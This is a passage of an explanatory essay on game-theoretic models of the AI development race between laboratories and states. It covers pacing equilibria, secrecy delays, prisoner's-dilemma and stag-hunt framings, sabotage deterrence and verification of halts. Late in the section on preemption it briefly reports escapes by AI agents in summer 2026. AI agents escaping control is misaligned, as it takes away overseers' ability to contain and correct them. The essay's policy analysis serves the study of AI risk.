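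The market rewards safety work more when customers themselves would suffer from a failure. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay for work that prevents a disaster affecting everyone. Suppose such a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, of which one customer would bear $1,000. Research that lowers the disaster's probability by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to the world but only $10 to that customer, who would benefit just as much if somebody else paid for it.

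## When rivals slow down together without an enforcer

In most of the race models so far, each developer chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to its rivals, but real laboratories watch each other and can change speed. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which recounts this exchange, studies when firms that care only about profit would slow down without an enforceable agreement.

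### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. Safety knowledge, which neither firm controls, advances at a steady speed g between 0 and 1 and sets a safety threshold. A shared disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above this threshold, and the risk may grow as the leading firm gets further above it.

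Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if both advance.

A firm that slows alone from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both firms slow to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of that loss. Each firm weighs these losses against the risk it would avoid.

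That risk changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single number, the effective hazard. If disaster had this constant rate, an endless race starting at the threshold would be worth the same to the firms as the real race. The table shows how the effective hazard determines the outcome, with figures for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
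|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is possible, and always racing is not an equilibrium |

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If two level firms keep pace with the threshold forever, each gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit. If both race, each gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.345. Both firms would therefore prefer that they both keep pace, but neither can bring this about alone.

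Suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. The leader can slow to the speed of safety and let its rival catch up.

| What happens | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| The leader races at once | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows, and the rival keeps racing after catching up | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows, and the rival paces after catching up | 0.3699 |

If the leader is certain that its rival will always race, it races too. But it loses little by slowing down to test its rival, since it can speed up again if the rival does not slow down. So pacing is worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least about 17 percent likely to pace, compared with the 80 percent needed in the stag hunt.

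In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader lets it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but American policy is meant to prevent China from catching up. A government that wants to keep its lead no matter what could not follow this strategy.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. Firms far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long time in danger without growth. If risk in the example rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, two firms at the same level are no longer willing to wait once they are about 0.65 above it, which would happen after 1.3 periods of racing.

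### Why low risk leads to racing

A firm at the front can guarantee itself the payoff from racing, because the worst its rival can do is race too. If that payoff is larger than the payoff from pacing, one firm will break away from any lasting slowdown, whatever its rival threatens. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, two firms starting level at the threshold will race forever in every equilibrium, even when they can respond to everything that has happened.

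A risk low enough that firms race may still be very high for everyone else. At a constant hazard of 0.4, which is below the lower cutoff in the example, there is a 33 percent chance of disaster in each period, and disaster is eventually certain if the race never ends.

Faster safety progress helps because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. The table keeps the hazard above the threshold at 0.4.

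| Speed of safety (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Safety research can therefore also make a slowdown acceptable to firms that would otherwise race. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

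Patience helps when risk grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. If risk stays constant above the threshold, patience does not change which outcomes are possible.

### Models that rivals cannot see

A laboratory may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead if both race from then on.

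With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, pacing is worth 0.4. Secretly racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.395 if it notices after half a period, and 0.410 if it notices after a full period. Secretly racing therefore becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 0.61 periods. Because the length of a period is arbitrary, we cannot infer from this how many months of secrecy real laboratories could tolerate.

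The delay matters only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms would not pace even with perfect information. Above the upper cutoff, they can pace however long the delay, because racing ahead is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody notices.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each laboratory could shorten the delay. Rivals must learn what the evaluators find about a company's speed, so a confidential report to the company's own board would not reassure them. The evaluators need not publish technical details, which could help a rival catch up, as long as they can reliably report whether the company is keeping to the agreed pace.

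### Doubts about whether a rival will stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop developing but can never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where further progress would add less to its profits than the risk would take away, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, an endless race becomes a possible equilibrium. In the main example, this happens only when the average delay exceeds 15 periods, because the danger is severe enough to make stopping worthwhile even when news travels slowly.

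Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, perhaps because it thinks the danger is imaginary. With an average delay of two periods, the same example gives these results.

| Belief that the rival is willing to stop | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop at once or never |
| Above 17.4% | Willing firms will probably stop if trust is high enough |

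If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms still race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are low because, in the example, a disaster is very likely if the race continues.

When trust is low, faster news that a rival has stopped can keep willing firms racing. If two willing firms each see only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, they can still stop together when news takes three periods on average to arrive. When it takes one period, each waits for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When it takes half a period, stopping first is worthwhile again because a willing rival will follow quickly. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement to stop on a common date, unless the rivals also have more reason to trust each other.

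### Near and distant goals

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating their best strategy. The race has many rounds. Teams earn something in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that skips safety work saves the cost of that work and moves s times as fast, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

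When the finish is near, the prize matters most. Two unsafe teams reach the finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Both teams are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when s(1 − p) is less than 1. If s is 1.5, p must be above about 33 percent.

But safe teams may also meet unsafe ones. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. In both cases it gets its share s times as fast, but only with probability 1 − p. If a team is equally likely to meet either type, being safe pays better only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, which for s = 1.5 means p is above 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, all teams would do better if all were safe, but they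 learn from each other to be unsafe.

The researchers also include teams that play tit for tat, starting out safe. When the goal is near, this strategy does not help, because one slow round is enough to lose the race. When the goal is distant, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and a tit-for-tat team falls behind an unsafe rival in only one round. An earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), found that reciprocity can then keep most teams safe even when monitoring is weak.

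This agrees with the repeated race game, where players hold back only if future rounds matter enough. A company that advertises superintelligence as imminent may therefore weaken its rivals' reasons for restraint, even if the forecast is wrong.

Han and colleagues warn against regulating every race in the same way. In a short race, teams earn more by being unsafe if the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe development in a short race can reduce welfare by holding back useful innovation. But "welfare" in the 2019 model means the teams' average payoff. A 30 percent risk may be worth taking for a developer and still be unacceptable to everyone who would suffer from the disaster.

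### What makes laboratories hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan also tries to separate the reasons three laboratories would race to AI that surpasses human scientists instead of following a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, the only reason to hurry is impatience, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the required reduction triples to 0.75 points. Arriving earlier also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points to the required reduction.

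| Situation | Required reduction in hazard | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate decisions, no prize for speed | 0.75 points | 55 months | 12% |
| Race for the prize | 8.3 points | 18 months | 75% |

The risk under the common rule falls from 6 to about 4 percent if the laboratories also spend a quarter of their computing power on safety instead of a twentieth.

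Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the prize would then close only 39 percent of the original gap. The shares depend on the order because the prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75.

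Both causes therefore matter, but we can infer little about the real industry from their exact shares, because Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed speed. If racing took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose how much to spend on research. The accord could make the race safer by increasing safety work. But if it made safety research more productive, the laboratories would speed up in response, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

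A voluntary limit on speed would not hold in this model either. If one laboratory cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 57 percent. But each laboratory in the model sets a single level of research for the whole race, so none can punish a rival that speeds up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, so they may slow down together without an outside enforcer. The accord could help companies do the same if its auditors told each company how fast the others were moving, but it does not require the audit results to be public.

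### More rivals and different fears

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. With more firms, at least one is more likely to race. Han and colleagues found that adding teams widens the range of risks at which everyone would prefer safety but unsafe teams win. In Gan's scenario, going from two laboratories to four raises the risk from 53 to 81 percent, even if the number of laboratories has no direct effect on the danger.

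If every firm sees immediately when another stops, the number of firms matters less. In *Racing to Ruin*, the last firm still developing would stop once the risk is high enough. The second-to-last firm therefore expects that if it stops, the last will follow, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier firm. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could change if runners-up also add to the danger, because a firm that stopped would then make the race safer for the rest and might encourage them to continue.

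Firms may also disagree about the risk. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts point out in an early research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, that teams with a low estimate of the danger will skip safety measures more often. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and A puts the effective hazard at 1.2 while B puts it at 0.4. B will race whatever A does or promises. Evidence that convinced B the danger was greater could do more for cooperation than better monitoring.

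Firms may keep developing AI even when they agree the risk is high. Suppose the models already in use could cause a disaster even after development ends. A firm then weighs the profit from further progress against the added danger, not the total danger. If each step raises the hazard by 0.05 and the discount rate is 0.1, profits must rise by 25 percent to make up for the added hazard when it starts at 0.1, but by only 10 percent when it starts at 0.4. If the step would raise profits by 20 percent, the firm stops at the lower hazard and continues at the higher one. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect.

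### Leads that rivals cannot undo

All this cooperation depends on rivals being able to respond to a breach. If a firm or state could use a short lead to disable its competitors, they would have no time to carry out their threat to race.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped, using an illustrative pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months, because about 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. However, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster the longer the pause lasted. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

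In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and a secret advance 3.2 if the other side does not find it in time. If getting caught leads to an open race, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a secret advance. But the monitors must find a secret project before it catches up, so they have to work harder as the time it needs to catch up shrinks. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring would cost as much as the countries gain from the pause, so the agreement would no longer be worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

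A pause between more equal rivals is harder to sustain. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Two countries with equally advanced AI could sustain the agreement only if a cheater needed a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage. Gan assumed the payoffs, so negotiators should not use these figures to set the length of a real treaty. The figures do suggest that a treaty should strengthen monitoring over time, or limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

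### What concern for outsiders would change

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fear a disaster only because it would end their profits. Moral concern for outsiders would make them more cautious. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, a firm that counts the harm to others as m times its own loss would act as if the hazard were multiplied by 1 + m.

A little concern for others may be enough to let rivals slow down together. Suppose a disaster would cost a firm $1 trillion and everyone else $100 trillion, and the hazard is 0.4. Two selfish firms would race because the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. If each gave the losses of others a weight of 1 percent, the hazard would count as 0.8 and pacing would become possible. With a weight above 1.5 percent, it would count as more than 1, and always racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But this concern loses influence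 if the firm's potential profits from AI grow while the harm to others stays the same.

Selfish firms may also cooperate in ways that are bad for outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh found that, under some conditions, two firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by both keeping to a safe pace. An agreement between competitors therefore does not prove that they are protecting the public.

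If one firm cares about outsiders and its rival does not, the first firm can reduce the danger only while it is ahead. Once the rival catches up and keeps racing, the rival's progress determines the risk, and the first firm cannot reduce it by slowing down further.

A moral commitment to pace whatever the rival does can even start a race. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a selfish rival gets 0.4 by pacing alongside the committed firm and 0.417 by racing ahead of it, which leaves the committed firm with only 0.256. If the committed firm could see a breach at once and would respond by racing, the rival could expect only 0.345 from breaking away, so it would pace. In this model, an unconditional commitment fails throughout the middle region, where a promise to pace as long as the rival does could keep both firms safe.

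## Whether a halt can serve a state's own interest

The American and Chinese governments can each order every laboratory in their own country to stop, but neither can order the other to do the same. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Roussel and colleagues quote a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This objection rests on the assumption that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

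### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal pace of development or a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

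A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also brings the cost c on itself. Racing is therefore the better reply to a cautious rival when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 1.6. The table shows one country's payoffs when the cost is below 1.6 and when it is above 1.6.

| Outcome | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 |
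|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It holds back alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is 1 and a stag hunt if it is 3. At a cost of 3, each should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 53 percent likely to do so. This threshold is 1.6/c, where c is the cost, so a cost of 16 would lower it to 10 percent.

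But even if the danger is enormous, holding back is not the best reply to a rival who races, because the rival has already exposed both countries to all of it. Abraham and colleagues note that this would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If one racer lowers each side's payoff by 1 and two racers lower it by 3, a country facing a racer gets 3.4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so the game becomes chicken.

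A halt can also serve a state's own interest when AGI may take many rounds to arrive, as in the repeated race game. Suppose the cost is 1 and both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both race for good. If they earn the same profits at either pace until AGI arrives, a country that accelerates first gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later. Holding back is worth 6, so it is the better choice as long as AGI is less than 62.5 percent likely to arrive in any one round.

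Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. The analysis starts from a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up along the way, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous capabilities. In both RAND models, the case for restraint depends on how much the two governments fear a shared disaster.

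### The case for a game of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumption of those who want to race, that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other great power. They argue that this assumption makes racing a bad idea. A rival that shared it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a great power could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control. Even if control held, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which might end the liberal democracy the race was meant to protect.

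Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Read as their argument requires, their example gives each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same.

Another of their examples shows how a state could still choose to build. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that cares only about national survival and regards these outcomes as equally bad will go ahead. If it thought the chance of a Chinese project was 5 percent, it would hold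 back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the same payoffs as the example race game and revise them in three steps.

| Reason for the change | Both hold back | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each | None is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each | None is enough |
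| Winning may not be decisive | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each | 100% |
| Cooperation makes AI safer and eases tensions | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each | 33% |

The first change reflects several dangers, including having less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if stopping when a model fails them would put a country too far behind in the race. Laws and treaties take time too, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

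The second change is more disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival could steal its models or train its own on their outputs. They put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five stops the most capable states. Military power also depends on how many drones and other weapons a country can build. AI that rapidly improved itself might still produce a large enough lead, but the faster it improved, the harder it would be to control.

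The third change turns the game into a stag hunt. Before it, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The payoff of 5 assumes that the two governments could cooperate successfully on safety, so an official who doubts this has little reason to accept that figure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. They do not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

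### Roussel's four worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a disaster must be before a halt serves each state's interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, while a loss of control is worth −C to both. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and one that wins after pausing has none. Four things determine what the states do:

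- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on a lead or a sprint.

Let r be the risk from racing, and q a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state will pause too when

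C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1

If its rival races, the state will pause only when

C ≥ (W(1 − r)/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1

Applying these conditions to both states gives four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

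| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A safe loss is worth 0 here, so a C of 1.6 means that disaster is worse than losing by 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. Equal rivals will race if C is below 1.6. Above that, a halt is possible, but each rival needs to trust the other until C reaches 8.9.

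A small lead gives the laggard more reason to sprint, so the states race at values of C where equal rivals could have agreed to stop. But it also makes the frontrunner more willing to pause alone, and the laggard will follow if C is high enough. With a larger lead, the frontrunner pauses at values of C where the laggard still thinks a sprint is worth the risk.

Lowering the stakes helps. If W falls to 0.7, equal rivals enter Trust at a C of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, a sprint is less likely to decide the race, so they enter Trust at 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2.

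### The 15 percent, and whether fear is rising

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. But the respondents were judging the danger of advanced AI in general, not how much danger a race adds compared with a pause. A state that pauses before building superintelligence would probably still face some risk, which Roussel and colleagues set at zero in their model.

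The figure sets both the danger of racing and, through r/σ, how much speed a racer gains. The next table varies the risk for equal rivals, first with the original formulas and then with the speed gain fixed at its value for a 15 percent risk.

| Risk from racing | Trust begins (original) | Safe Harmony begins (original) | Trust begins (fixed speed gain) | Safe Harmony begins (fixed speed gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
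| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the original version, a riskier race makes states more willing to stop together but less willing to stop alone, because a reckless rival also moves faster. If recklessness brings no extra speed, a higher risk makes both kinds of halt easier. In every row a halt is possible once C is high enough, so the main conclusion holds. But the model can't show whether C is that high for the United States and China.

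Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving closer to halting advanced AI development because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, a poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. A single poll can't show whether concern was growing. Trump revoked one of the policies they cite, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

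A poll from October 2025 is more relevant, since 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the few people who would order a halt may disagree. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

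### Racing at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much darker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference at all. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. The AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and otherwise both states lose D. The leader also spends I on deployment, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their average payoffs are:

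leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. Suppose V is 10, π is 0.5, I is 1 and the follower gets no benefit. If D is 20, the leader expects −6 and the follower −10. If D is 200, the leader expects −96 and the follower −100. Leading is better by 4 in both cases, although each state would prefer that nobody deployed.

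A state prefers leading to following once V exceeds 2, but when D is 20 it can expect to gain from deployment only once V exceeds 22. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range because it raises only the second value. If each state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a larger D even strengthens the motive to go first. If the believed advantage is 10 percentage points, going first is worth an extra 2 when D is 20 and an extra 20 when D is 200.

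This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough danger makes cooperation possible. According to the paper, they study a choice made before the race begins, whereas in its own model the rival is already accelerating. The two models therefore give the same best reply to a rival who is sure to race, but differ on whether a state should assume it faces such a rival.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that if A waits, there is a probability z that B will deploy, and if B doesn't, nobody will. When D is 20, waiting is worth −10z to A, so A should deploy only if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to. When D is 200, that threshold rises to 96 percent. So when a state has real doubt about whether its rival will deploy, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to wait.

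The paper also considers how to change the payoffs. Guaranteeing the follower about 48 percent of the prize would eliminate the suicide region in this example. A deposit that a state forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate could have a similar effect, but it would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, and no authority could collect it from Washington or Beijing. The paper predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race, because the winner still takes everything. In a modest test of this prediction, the escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led some companies to pause and helped put safety on the White House agenda, but neither government halted development.

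### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to hold rivals back without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project, so no state has much reason to try. The methods range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

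The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing alone only if rivals can see its project and reach it. Suppose that in the race game a rival notices a lone racer's project with probability v and can then wreck it with probability u, leaving the racer with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − vu), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if vu is above 1/4. The threat is strong enough if v and u are both 60 percent, but not if both are 40 percent.

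The rival must also be willing to attack. If it does nothing, it gets 0. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of restoring its payoff to 3, but might start a war that lowers its payoff by 100. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 1.8 percent. A cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on a nuclear power almost certainly would not.

These conditions may become harder to meet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could help developers find and repair their own security flaws, leaving missiles as the only effective threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model was inside. Deterrence also fails if one side does not realise that its project will provoke an attack. Better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre, so sabotage would probably only delay superintelligence.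 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise this form of deterrence in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that deterrence could buy time for safety research and diplomacy. They are unsure whether deterrence would be more likely than a race to lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, but in the first of Root's games both sides sabotage each other and grow more slowly as a result.

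Other RAND researchers propose making states less vulnerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for whatever an opponent's AI can do, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If such preparations worked, falling behind would be less disastrous, and a state would need less trust in its rivals to hold back.

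### Checking that the other side has stopped

In Abraham and colleagues' one-round model, governments that fear a disaster more can make do with weaker inspections. If the harm from a disaster is set at 1, a country races even when it is certain that its rival has stopped, so inspection alone achieves nothing. If the harm is 2, the country will stop only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival has stopped. Suppose it starts out thinking that its rival is as likely to be cheating as not, and that inspectors never raise false alarms. A clean report will then make it 80 percent sure only if the inspectors would catch at least three cheats in four. If the harm is 3, the country needs to be only 53 percent sure, and catching one cheat in eight is enough.

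Inspectors may also learn too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. This problem is easier to avoid when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology is not used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty on AI in general to succeed.

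They are more hopeful about halting superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody depends on the technology yet. States could keep the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add further checks.

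But the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and may use the same model for both, so there may be no separate project for inspectors to find. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

Inspection could be dangerous near the end of a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a leader can relax as long as inspectors confirm that its rival is far from AGI. But a laggard who learns that the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the prize.

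### Steps towards an agreement

Amodei's plan of September 2026 left agreements with authoritarian states until last. Such agreements can require very different amounts of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that rivals could share safety techniques and cooperate to prevent severe misuse. A country would lose little if its rival broke such a promise. Rivals could also adopt the same safety tests without limiting what AI can do. A country that ran these tests alone would lose some time, so it would want evidence that its rival was testing too. A joint decision not to build AGI requires the most trust, because a secret breach might be decisive. Starting with the easier agreements would give inspectors practice and create contacts between officials, though small steps prove little about a country's intentions.

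In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent by agreeing that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to AI.

The American government has since talked mainly about winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Trump insisted in September 2026 that the country was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. In November, he told Reuters that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the country far behind China. But later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

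China's position is less clear. In July 2025, its government proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, but it has not offered to halt development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about using AI throughout its economy than about building the most advanced models. Chinese companies can be more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

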